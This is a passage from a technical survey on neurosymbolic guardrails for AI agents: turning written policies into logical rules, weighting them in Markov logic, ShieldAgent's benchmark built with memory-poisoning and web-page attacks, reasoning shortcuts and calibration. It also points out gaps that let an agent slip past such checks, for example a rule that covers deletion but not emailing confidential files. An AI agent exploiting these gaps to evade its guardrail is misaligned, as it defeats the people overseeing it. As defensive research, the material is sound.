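This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' claim, which covers only requirements that code can verify. The 33 requirements that code can't verify are mostly about tone, made-up information, following a procedure and common sense. Some of these can be reworded so that code can check them, but the rewording has drawbacks. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest enforcing it by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the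 word "compensation", so a customer who asks to be paid for the delay would get nothing.

### Choosing a hard rule, a soft rule or a learned judge

The choice depends first on where the facts come from. If every fact a rule uses is on record or is part of the action the agent is about to take, and the designer can't think of an exception worth allowing, the rule should be hard and should run outside the model. Adding a weight would only make violations possible again. If the facts are estimates and several need to be combined, a soft rule uses them better than separate cut-offs do. If nobody can express the condition in predicates, the remaining option is a learned judge, usually another language model that reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict.

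| Requirement | What it depends on | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancel a flight that has departed | Booking record | Hard rule in the booking system |
| Give each message exactly one action | The network's own labels | Hard rule in the output layer |
| Treat self-harm instructions as unsafe | Classifier scores | Soft rule on every message, then a cut-off |
| Stay neutral and avoid medical opinions | Wording of the whole reply | Learned judge |

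Most real systems will need a mixture of these approaches. A soft rule can take a judge's verdict as one more uncertain predicate, and a hard rule can act on the result, for example by blocking any reply whose probability of being unsafe is above one third. Training penalties and rewards are worth adding to any of these, because the rules will rarely have to interrupt a model that has learned to avoid forbidden actions. They can also take little computation. Marra and colleagues point out that training can use approximate signals, while certifying each output may take far more computation.

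A hard rule also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an action. If the system refuses to cancel a ticket, the booking stays as it was and the customer can phone the airline. But refusing to answer a person who has just written about suicide can itself cause harm, so the policy for that case has to specify the alternative reply as carefully as the prohibition.

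## Turning a written policy into predicates and rules

Companies write policies for employees, who fill the gaps with common sense. An automated check can't do this, so someone must first translate each sentence into predicates and logical rules, which usually loses some of the meaning.

A sentence in the handbook of GitLab, a software company, forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation, whether the information belongs to GitLab or to its users. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) shows this policy beside the rule that the ShieldAgent system extracted from it. ShieldAgent is a guardrail for web agents, which are language models that operate websites on a person's behalf. It uses GPT-4o for most of the translation from policies into rules.

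### From the handbook to a rule

The first step is to isolate the requirements. This sentence contains four, one for each verb, or eight if GitLab's data and its users' data need separate treatment. ShieldAgent stores each policy with its definitions, scope, original wording and source reference, so that a reader can interpret it without the rest of the handbook. But the record for this policy wrongly defines confidential information as "Unauthorized access, modification, or dissemination of protected data". This describes the offence instead of the information, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a file is confidential.

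Each predicate should be observable, meaning that the guardrail can tell whether it is true from the screen, a database or the agent's past actions. Deletion is easy to observe, and so is confidentiality if files carry labels. Most of the loss of meaning occurs in translating "authorised". In a company, authorisation comes from somebody, covers particular actions on particular data, and can expire. ShieldAgent reduces it to a single predicate about whether the user may "perform actions on the data", so an employee whose manager let her read a salary file is also authorised to delete it. A predicate authorised(U, A, D), for user U, action A and data D, separates reading from deleting, but the company then needs records of who may do what to which data. The guardrail in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It ties a customer's confirmation to one exact proposed action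 and one version of the database, and accepts it only once.

"Reasonable" is harder to translate into a predicate, because no database field records it. If a policy requires staff to answer complaints within a reasonable time, the translator can replace the phrase with "within 48 hours" or use a learned model to judge each case. The 48-hour rule is checkable, but it changes the policy, and it would count a three-day delay over a public holiday as a violation even though most managers would excuse it. The learned model keeps the original wording, but its interpretation may differ from what the company meant. ShieldAgent's prompts encourage the first solution, since they tell GPT-4o to make every predicate specific, unambiguous and directly verifiable.

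With these predicates, the rule for deletion is

confidential(D) ∧ ¬authorised(U, delete, D) ⇒ ¬delete(U, D)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It is easy to get the direction of such a rule wrong. ShieldAgent's own prompt gives GPT-4o an example of how to translate "only authorized users can access personal data":

authorised ∧ has_legitimate_need ⇒ access_personal_data

An intruder who reads the data satisfies this rule because its condition is false, while an authorised employee with a legitimate need breaks it by not reading the data. The rule also adds a "legitimate need" that the policy sentence doesn't mention. A correct translation puts access in the condition: access_personal_data ⇒ authorised.

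Rules about the order of events are also easy to mistranslate. ShieldAgent writes rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic and evaluates them over the sequence of an agent's steps. Translating the handbook's rule as "no deletion until authorisation" makes it too strict, because in ShieldAgent's version of the logic, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually. A session in which nobody authorises or deletes anything would break the rule, so the translator has to add "or no deletion ever happens".

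Splitting the compound rule then gives one rule per verb. The rule Chen and colleagues print for the GitLab sentence covers only deletion. Unless the set also has rules for the other three verbs, an agent can email the confidential file to a stranger without breaking a rule.

Large rule sets also need merging, because different documents repeat the same requirement. The *SAGE* pipeline (2026) extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents, and 117 of those rules were duplicates. Duplicates matter more when rules have weights, because breaking two copies of a rule doubles the penalty. But a program that merges predicates with similar names could easily treat consent and permission as the same thing. Elsewhere in the ShieldAgent paper, is_user_authorized means that the user has consented to a deletion, while the GitLab rule uses is_authorized_user for somebody with permission to act.

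### Having people check the result

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which means that every requirement has a rule, from faithfulness, which means that every rule is based on a requirement. A reviewer can easily confuse the two. Numbering the requirements and linking each to its rules exposes gaps in either direction, and would immediately show that three of GitLab's four verbs had no rule. To test faithfulness, a language model translates each rule back into English without seeing the original sentence, so that it can't copy the wording, and the pipeline compares the translation with the original.

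In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also translate the English back into logic and use a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Equivalence is evidence of a faithful translation, but the check misses errors that the model makes both times, such as taking "authorised" to mean "consented".

People still have to settle the doubtful cases. The SAGE pipeline sends 28.6% of its rules to human reviewers, and its automatic judge agreed with experts on 93% of 300 test labels. But people don't review formal policies well without help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study of this problem. On the hardest part, participants reviewing a policy change were right 39% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when a tool described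 exactly which requests the policy allowed. Reviewers would probably do better looking at cases the rule would block or allow than at the rule itself.

### How ShieldAgent organises its rules

After extraction, ShieldAgent alternates between two stages. In the first, GPT-4o corrects mistranslated rules, replaces unobservable predicates and splits compound rules. If the budget doesn't cover every rule, it starts with the vaguest. To estimate vagueness, Chen and colleagues represent each predicate as a vector, average its similarity to the k most similar predicates of the same type, and give each rule the score of its vaguest predicate. This measures how much a predicate resembles others, which isn't quite the same as vagueness. A vague predicate such as reasonable_delay could score as concrete just because no other predicate is about delays.

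The second stage groups similar predicates and has GPT-4o merge redundant ones, along with their rules. It repeats this until nothing changes or the budget runs out. In ShieldAgent, human experts "may" then review the result, so this review is optional.

ShieldAgent distinguishes action predicates, such as delete_data, from state predicates, such as is_private. It clusters rules with related state predicates, then builds a separate circuit for each action from every cluster that mentions it. An agent about to delete a file triggers only the deletion circuit. ShieldAgent plans how to determine whether each state predicate is true, then searches the history, runs yes-or-no checks or calls a moderation service, and records each answer as true or false. Program code then checks each rule, and a Markov logic network combines the results.

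### What the weights do once the facts are fixed

By the time the probabilistic step begins, the state predicates are fixed and only the action can vary. That leaves two possible worlds, one where the agent acts and one where it doesn't. Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules that hold if it acts, and S₀ the total if it doesn't. With the Markov logic formula,

$$P_1=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_0}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_0)}}$$

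and P₀ is 1 − P₁. ShieldAgent's "relative safety condition" allows the action if P₁ − P₀ is at least ε, a threshold the user sets. For any ε between −1 and 1, this is the same as

$$S_1-S_0\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The condition compares two weighted sums. Each rule contributes minus its weight if the action breaks it, plus its weight if the action satisfies it and inaction would break it, and zero otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as in logistic regression, which adds weighted features and passes the total through this S-shaped function. Here the features come from rules that a person can read.

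Suppose ε is −0.5, which allows an action to break rules with a total weight of up to 1.10. Deleting a confidential file without authorisation breaks a rule of weight 2, so S₁ − S₀ is −2, P₁ is 0.12, and ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. An action that broke only a rule of weight 0.6 would pass. If the pruning missed an accidental duplicate of that rule, the total would be 1.2 and ShieldAgent would block the same action.

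If ε is zero and every rule is a prohibition with a positive weight, the sizes of the weights make no difference, because breaking any rule makes the total negative. The reversed rule from the prompt never counts against an intruder, and with a positive weight it counts in favour of access by an authorised person.

ShieldAgent also includes "physical rules", such as one classifying private data as "red data", to compensate for wrongly assigned predicates. These rules don't mention the action, so each has the same truth value in both worlds and cancels out. They could help only if some state predicate were still uncertain, but ShieldAgent has already rounded every fact to true or false. R²-Guard keeps its classifiers' scores in the calculation.

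Chen and colleagues train the weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating them all as hard would block too many safe actions. For each training example the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\,-y\,(P_1-P_0)\big)$$

where y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. Take prohibitions that already have positive weights. An unsafe action that breaks one has no loss, so training leaves the weight alone. A safe action that breaks one pushes the weight down. An unsafe action that breaks no rule also has no loss, so training can quieten a bad rule but can't make up for one that extraction missed.

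### ShieldAgent's results

To test the system, Chen and colleagues collected 960 instructions for six web environments. A web agent first carried them out while following the policies. Two attacks then made it break at least one extracted policy, either by planting false examples in its memory or by altering the web page. The breakdown by environment lists 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe trajectories, or complete records of the agent's steps. Human annotators reviewed these labels and the violated policies. Because the attacks targeted policies that had already been extracted, the benchmark can't be used to find requirements that the extraction missed.

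In the table, the first figure is for attacks on the agent's memory and the second for attacks on the web page. Rule recall is the share of violated rules that the guardrail identifies.

| Guardrail | Accuracy (%) | False positives (%) | Rule recall (%) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3 / 75.8 | 7.6 / 6.6 | 31.5 / 31.5 | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, rule by rule | 82.0 / 81.6 | 18.1 / 15.0 | 69.0 / 75.0 | 75.3 / 80.1 |
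| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 81.4 / 84.8 | 14.3 / 10.7 | 55.9 / 70.0 | 62.3 / 58.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4 / 91.7 | 5.6 / 4.0 | 87.5 / 92.7 | 31.1 / 33.8 |

These are large improvements, but neither the paper nor its appendix tests ShieldAgent with only the weights removed. The closest comparison is the rule-by-rule method, which flags a trajectory as soon as GPT-4o finds one violation and has by far the most false positives. That fits the argument for soft rules, but the method also lacks ShieldAgent's tools, memory of past checks and two specially trained checking models, any of which could explain the difference.

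Chen and colleagues also ran the guardrails alongside a working agent, giving it feedback at each step, and measured how often the agent complied with policy in the tasks it completed.

| Environment | Agent alone (%) | With rule-by-rule checks (%) | With ShieldAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Content management | 53.2 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| Reddit | 45.9 | 55.4 | 60.2 |
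| GitLab | 22.8 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| Maps | 67.9 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| SuiteCRM (customer records) | 36.0 | 41.0 | 55.9 |

Compliance on GitLab more than doubles, but about half of the completed tasks still break a policy. Evidently, 90% accuracy on recorded trajectories doesn't lead to 90% compliance when the agent has to act on the feedback.

### Policies that weighted rules express badly

Some policies don't fit this form, even when translated well. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) argue that weighted rules and probabilistic circuits can't make one question depend on the answer to another, count occurrences in a text, or repeat a check over passages chosen during evaluation. Their system compiles a policy into narrow questions for a small language model, joined by ordinary Python code.

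One policy used to test SCOPE requires a support agent to escalate a conversation when a customer has raised the same unresolved issue at least three times. With the weakest model tested, SCOPE was right 82% of the time, compared with 58% for RLIE, which combines natural-language rules by logistic regression. On a second task, checking research plans, SCOPE scored 87% and RLIE 73%. RLIE learns its rules from labelled examples instead of the policy text, so the form of the rules may explain only part of the gap. A designer can also have code count how often the issue was raised and pass the result to a weighted rule as a predicate, raised_three_times, but then the code makes most of the decision.

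### How accurately language models translate policies

Published accuracy figures range from under 5% to over 99%, mostly because researchers measure different things. The most informative test for company policies is in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), which translated 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems. An open-weight model filled in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code turned the forms into a policy.

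The translations were faithful for 95.7% of sentences, counting those with minor problems such as a slightly too general name. For 77.0% of sentences, the translation had no problems. Only 44.5% exactly matched the rules a human annotator had written, but exact matching treats appointment_detail and appointment_details as different answers. The researchers graded the translations themselves, with help from a language model, but didn't know which system had produced each one.

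If errors are independent, a rate of 95.7% per sentence means that a fifty-sentence policy is translated entirely faithfully about one time in nine. Of the 31 unfaithful translations, 18 recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing contains another, seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition. Checks on the form of the rules miss many mistakes of meaning. They found only 11 of 120 permissions that researchers had deliberately widened, for example from a patient's identifier to the whole record. Translating the rules back into English did much better on the system's own errors, catching 26 of the 31 while sending 10.5% of sentences to a person.

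A correctly translated policy can still lose meaning when it is exported to enforcement software. The software that Habib and colleagues used can't evaluate conditions, so their first export made 98 of 715 permissions unconditional. For example, a student allowed to register only until a deadline could then register at any time. They recommend a stricter export that denies those permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

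The figures above 99% cover only translations or conclusions that a system accepted. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), experts confirmed 629 of 634 temporal-logic formulas that an automatic loop had accepted, but when human participants made that decision, the acceptance rate was 72.1%. Amazon's system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* is more than 99% sound, so when it certifies that a statement follows from a policy, it is almost always right. It may still fail to certify many statements that do follow.

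Small models score near the bottom of the range when their output has to match a reference formula. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, and the weakest produced a logically equivalent translation on its first try 4.2% of the time. Training another small model on a larger model's output raised its rate from 15.6% to 44.1%. These tests used general logic sentences. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports strong results on sentence-level logic from models built for dialogue.

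None of these figures covers requirements that the translators left out on purpose. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft rules for retail, airline and telecom agents, corrected them by hand and formalised only the parts that a check on tool calls could enforce. Their guardrail blocked every call that the formal rules forbade. A language model that judged the same agents against the full written policy still found violations in 5.6% of episodes, down from 9.7% without the guardrail. The judge makes mistakes, but some of the remaining violations presumably involve parts of the policy that were never turned into rules.

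### Rules mined from behaviour

Some norms have no written source. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, extract constraints on robots from recordings of acceptable driving and navigation. They use signal temporal logic, which applies temporal rules to measured quantities such as speed and distance. A formula Φ has a robustness ρ(τ, Φ) on a recording τ, which is positive when the recording satisfies the formula and grows with the margin. An evolutionary search looks for the formula that maximises

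$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D^+}\,\rho(\tau,\Phi)-\lambda_-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D^-}\max(0,\rho(\tau,\Phi))-\lambda_c\,\text{complexity}(\Phi)$$

D⁺ contains the recordings, and D⁻ contains copies altered so that, for example, the robot crowds a pedestrian. 𝔼 is an average, and the two λ coefficients set the penalties for accepting altered copies and for complexity. The researchers specify only which direction is worse, such as being closer to people, and the search finds the thresholds.

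The method recovered a rule to stop at red lights, along with speed caps and minimum distances, from driving logs. Recordings of people steering a robot along pavements yielded 17 unweighted conditions that must always hold, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres. When a policy's next action would break one of these conditions and somebody is close, a shield replaces it with the available action that has the best predicted robustness. In a driving simulator, the strictest version cut collisions from 14 to 4, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. For two simulated navigation policies, the shield prevented 82% and 93% of the contacts that stopping would have avoided, with little effect on how often the policies reached their goals.

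Mining could supply a number for a policy that tells robots to keep a "reasonable distance" from pedestrians. But the mined value of 0.48 metres reflects how close the human operators came, and nobody asked pedestrians what distance they considered reasonable. One mined condition requires a clearance of 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby. This would let a robot come closer in a crowd, though the operators may have done so only because they had no room. Another limits the steering command to 1.000, which is probably just the end of the joystick's range. Nukapotula and colleagues also report formulas that fit only one route and formulas that were always true. They handle these with limits on the grammar, penalties for complexity and checks on which signals are available.

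The altered copies largely determine which norms the search can find. Removing every alteration to speed and similar quantities eliminated 90% of the detection those alterations had added, and removing the alterations to crowding eliminated 96%. Changing the size of the alterations sixteenfold moved the thresholds by a median of only 0.6%. In simulation, the mined pavement conditions flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and raised false alarms in 22% of the contact-free periods.

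Mining also assumes that all the recorded behavior is acceptable. If most drivers in a log exceed the speed limit, the mined speed cap will probably exceed it too. Altered copies with even faster driving won't correct the cap, because they show only that faster is worse, and the threshold still comes from the recorded drivers.

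## Connecting predicates to neural network outputs

A correctly translated rule about pedestrians is useless if the system can't detect them, which in a neurosymbolic system is a neural network's job. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose network looks at a dashcam image and gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that it must stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

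For text, a language model's probability of answering "yes" to a question can be used in the same way, as it is in OpenAI's graders. In both cases the reasoner uses the numbers without checking them, so correct reasoning from wrong probabilities produces a wrong verdict.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, of the messages it gives a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, 20% should be unsafe. An accurate detector can still be poorly calibrated, as when it is right 95% of the time but reports 99.9% confidence in every answer. Researchers often measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

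Suppose a message scores 0.95 for containing self-harm instructions and 0.02 for being unsafe, but 20% of messages with that unsafe score are actually unsafe. The detector is then badly overconfident. The table shows the results of applying the moderation rule from the earlier example, in Markov logic, with the detector's unsafe score of 0.02 and with the corrected score of 0.20.

| Unsafe score | P(unsafe) with a rule of weight 2 | P(unsafe) with a hard rule |
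|---|---|---|
| 0.02, as reported | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.20, corrected | 0.58 | 0.83 |

With a cut-off of one third, the system blocks the message if it uses the corrected score and allows the message if it uses the reported one. Even the hard rule doesn't change this. A rule of weight 2 can add at most 2 to the log odds that a message is unsafe, and a score of 0.02 corresponds to starting log odds of −3.9.

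The same error has little effect in the ProbLog program with two separate causes, where P(unsafe) is 0.86 with the reported score and 0.88 with the corrected one. In that program, a low score means only that one cause probably didn't operate, and isn't evidence of safety. But nothing in the program can offset a score that is too high.

Builders can often correct overconfidence with labelled examples, for instance by dividing every log odds by a constant. Dividing by 2.8 turns a probability of 0.02 into 0.20. But the correction applies only to inputs like the labelled ones, so a detector calibrated on customer complaints may still be overconfident about medical questions.

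### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

Checking calibration requires labels for the predicate itself. Many neurosymbolic systems learn without them, because marking every object in every image is expensive. Developers supply only the correct final decision, and training adjusts the network until the rules produce that decision. As a result, a predicate can come to represent something its name doesn't suggest.

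*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the driving rule. A network could report a red light whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never report a pedestrian. The car would still stop whenever it should, so training would not correct the error. If developers then reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network reported a red light.

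| Actual scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stops | Goes | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |

If a network labels every pedestrian as a red light, an ordinary car that must stop for both will still stop for a child, but the system's explanation will cite a red light. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network reaches correct decisions that comply with the rules by giving its predicates unintended meanings. With the same network, an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights would drive at pedestrians while obeying every rule. A formal proof that the vehicle stops whenever pedestrian is true wouldn't reveal the problem, because the network never sets pedestrian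 to true.

A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P then Q" by never predicting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out. Adding the moderation rule to the Markov logic model lowered the probability that m1 contained instructions, and a network trained mainly on that rule could learn to satisfy it by reporting no instructions in any message.

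### Counting the possible meanings

Let g be the true values of the predicates in a scene, and let β be the rules, which turn predicate values into a decision. The network in effect applies a map α from the true values to the ones it reports. Its decisions are all correct if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The intended solution is the identity map α, and every other α that passes this test is a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts by counting the maps that pass, assuming that the image determines the predicates and the predicates determine the decision.

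The driving rule covers four scenes. The one with neither a pedestrian nor a red light must map to itself, since no other combination lets the car go. Each of the other three can map to any of the three combinations that make the car stop, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, only one of which is correct. More images of the same four scenes won't help identify the correct map, because all 27 already give the right decision in every scene. According to *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), when a network predicts each predicate separately, its random starting values determine which solution it learns.

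The cause is a symmetry, since pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable in the rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and examines whether a given set of constraints allows exactly one meaning. A builder can check this before training. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts. For a rule that checks whether an odd number of three predicates are true, it finds 24 shortcuts when the training data contain every combination and 192 when they contain only one example.

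### How often networks learn shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, on data that included every pair of digits but labeled only the sums. Among the runs that predicted the sums almost perfectly, 96.7% of those using DeepProbLog, 82.9% of those using semantic loss and all of those using Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. Choosing one of these frameworks over another therefore does little to prevent shortcuts.

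Bortolotti and colleagues built the ambulance test from computer-generated traffic scenes. They scored each model with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

| Model | Decisions | Predicates | Decisions under the emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Neural network without rules | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
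| Network without rules, using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

CLIP is a model pretrained by other researchers on images and their captions. The network that used it performed best on the emergency rules even though it had no explicit rules, so good pretraining may matter more here than logic. The predicate scores in the last two rows are less reliable because the researchers had to extract the predicates from the networks' internal activity.

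### Remedies and what they cost

Labeling the predicates is the most dependable remedy. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images with 21 predicates, labels raised DeepProbLog's predicate F1 from 39% to 60% in Marconato and colleagues' tests. The F1 for decisions fell from 71% to 68%, so a team that judged the system only by its decisions would have rejected the better-grounded version. The labels also have to be correct. Annotators had marked many of the predicates needed for left turns as absent, and the network learned to predict that they were absent.

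Another remedy is to train on a second task that uses the same predicates differently. If the car's network also has to produce correct decisions for the ambulance, only four of the 27 maps remain. All four identify pedestrians correctly, and they differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. In Marconato and colleagues' experiments with a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit F1 was 0% when it learned sums alone, 38% when it learned products alone and 99.8% when it learned both. This remedy requires collecting data for the second task, which for the ambulance means recordings of emergency driving.

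Processing each object separately also removes many shortcuts. It eliminated all of them in the digit-addition test when training covered every digit pair, but a dashcam image doesn't come divided into one piece for each predicate. It also failed when training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, where DeepProbLog's digit F1 was 0.1%. Neither labels for some digits nor a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image helped much alone, but combining both with a term that encourages the network to use all the digits raised F1 to 96%.

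Builders can now also take predicates from pretrained vision-language models, which avoids labelling by hand. Marra and colleagues warn that these predicates may inherit the models' errors as well as their knowledge.

If a builder can't rule out a shortcut, the system should at least be uncertain about which meaning is right. *Moose* (2026) describes two ways to do this. BEARS trains several networks that learn different shortcuts, and NeSyDM uses a diffusion model to represent whole combinations of predicates. If half the networks in an ambulance output "pedestrian" and half output "red light", the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, and an ambulance programmed to be cautious stops. Training several networks takes more computation and doesn't show which of them is right.

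### The dispute over independence

Most neurosymbolic systems assume that predicates are independent given the input. This is why the reasoner could multiply the scores for m1, and why a network with 20 predicates needs to output only 20 numbers instead of one for each of about a million possible worlds.

The assumption is harmless if the network gives each predicate a probability close to 0 or 1 and is right. It distorts results when uncertainty about one predicate is tied to uncertainty about another. Suppose a fogged camera shows that there is either a pedestrian or a red light ahead, with equal probability, but not both. The car must stop in either case. But if the network gives each predicate a probability of 0.5, multiplying gives a probability of only 0.75 that the car must stop. This rises to 1 only if the network gives at least one predicate a probability of 1, although the image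 doesn't show which one is true.

Assuming independence also makes backup detectors look more reliable than they are. If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians, multiplying the rates implies that together they miss only 1%. But if fog makes both miss the same pedestrians, the figure is 10%.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that semantic loss makes a network overconfident when it treats predicates as independent. Its example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. The loss reaches zero only when the network is certain that a particular one of the two lights is off, even if it has no evidence about which. The paper also shows that the best solutions are often disconnected, which makes training difficult.

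Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training data instead. Van Krieken and colleagues had trained only on examples that satisfied the constraint. Faronius and Dos Martires used images of ones and zeros to represent lights that were on or off, and added examples that violated the constraint. A model with independent predicates then learned to recognise each light almost perfectly. A network that output a single distribution over all four combinations did worse, usually favouring one permitted combination whatever the image showed.

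Later that year, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts once it includes violations. A violation occurs only when both lights are on, so the network can learn from it what "on" looks like. They also tried a task without this clue, in which the network sees two images, each a 0 or a 1, and is trained only on whether the digits differ. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere therefore changes no label. With independent predicates, the network learned to predict the label in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits. The expected calibration error was 55%, because the network was as confident in those 11 runs as in the others.

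A network that dropped the independence assumption, by conditioning its prediction of the second digit on the first, was just as overconfident when trained with the ordinary semantic loss. Training it with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over the permitted combinations reduced its calibration error to 10%. It still identified only 51% of the digits correctly, because the labels contained no information that could have improved its accuracy.

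The two groups are therefore right about different tasks. Assuming independence is an approximation that takes little computation and is often harmless if the training labels determine what each predicate means. If they don't, the assumption can produce confident scores that hide the ambiguity.

Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of neurosymbolic AI. Markov logic and NeuPSL let predicates depend on each other directly. DeepProbLog starts from independent facts, but a designer can add a shared cause, such as a fact for fog that makes both pedestrian detectors fail. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that such languages can express dependence, but note that benchmark programs usually don't. Even with Markov logic, a designer who knows that two detectors fail together still has to add that dependence to the model. R²-Guard's scoring formula, for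 example, starts by multiplying separate scores, and its rules connect only the predicates they mention.

### Using rules to detect unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on traffic signs will classify a photograph of a bedroom as some sign, often confidently. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data before a system acts on them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) does this with weighted rules that describe normal inputs, such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Separate networks identify the type, colour and shape of each sign. If one network classifies the sign as a stop sign and another classifies its colour as blue, the image is probably out of distribution.

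The outlier score of an image x is

$$D(x)=-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

where φ_i is 1 if the image satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise. Breaking the stop-sign rule, which has a learned weight of about 4.89, raises the score by that amount, so a person can see which rule caused an alarm. The method doesn't need the constant Z, which is the same for every image and doesn't affect their order. To add the rules to an existing detector, Kirchheim and Ortmeier multiply this score by the share of familiar images that the detector rates at least as unusual as x.

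They tested the method on about 40,000 images of German traffic signs and on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. For the traffic signs, they used 43 rules based on known colours and shapes. For the faces, an automatic search chose five rules from 702 candidates. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a random unfamiliar image receives a higher outlier score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

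| Base detector | Signs, alone | Signs, with rules | Faces, alone | Faces, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 99.8 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.2 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Energy score | 99.1 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 73.9 |
| Simplified Hopfield energy | 84.1 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

The rules improved all eight detectors tested on both datasets. However, the rules alone score 84.1 on faces, which makes the largest gains less impressive. Combining the rules with either of the last two detectors gives worse results than using the rules alone.

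An ensemble with hard rules scored almost the same as one with weighted rules on traffic signs, where the rules have few exceptions. On faces, the ensemble with hard rules scored only 54.5, compared with 90.4 for the weighted one. This supports soft rules, but the search had selected the face rules for the weighted method, and some would be absurd as hard rules. One requires every person to be young, and another requires everybody who wears heavy makeup to have grey hair. A Markov logic network can give such a rule a negative weight, so that breaking it counts as normal. A rule can therefore help detect unfamiliar images without being true, which makes the explanations harder to follow.

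Checking the 43 rules added several milliseconds per batch of images on an Nvidia A100 processor. For batches of more than 128 images, running the networks took most of the time. Needing separate networks for type, colour and shape is a bigger drawback. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier made the networks share most of their parameters, the score of the rules alone fell from 86 to 54, and adding the rules to an ensemble made the ensemble slightly worse. Networks that share parameters tend to make related mistakes, so if one classifies a bedroom as a stop sign, the others may also classify it as red and octagonal. The unfamiliar images were mostly scenes, wildlife and random noise, which are probably easier to detect than an altered real sign.

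### Checking each predicate

Good final decisions can hide most of these failures, so a builder should test each predicate against its own labels. Labelling a few hundred test images is practical even when labelling the whole training set isn't. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 300 randomly chosen images that contain one, its true miss rate on similar images is probably below 1%. The test set should include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, because a detector that confuses the two can look perfect when they appear together. A table of true against reported values will reveal a swap. A predicate that the network never uses is even easier to spot, because a detector on a busy street should sometimes report pedestrians.

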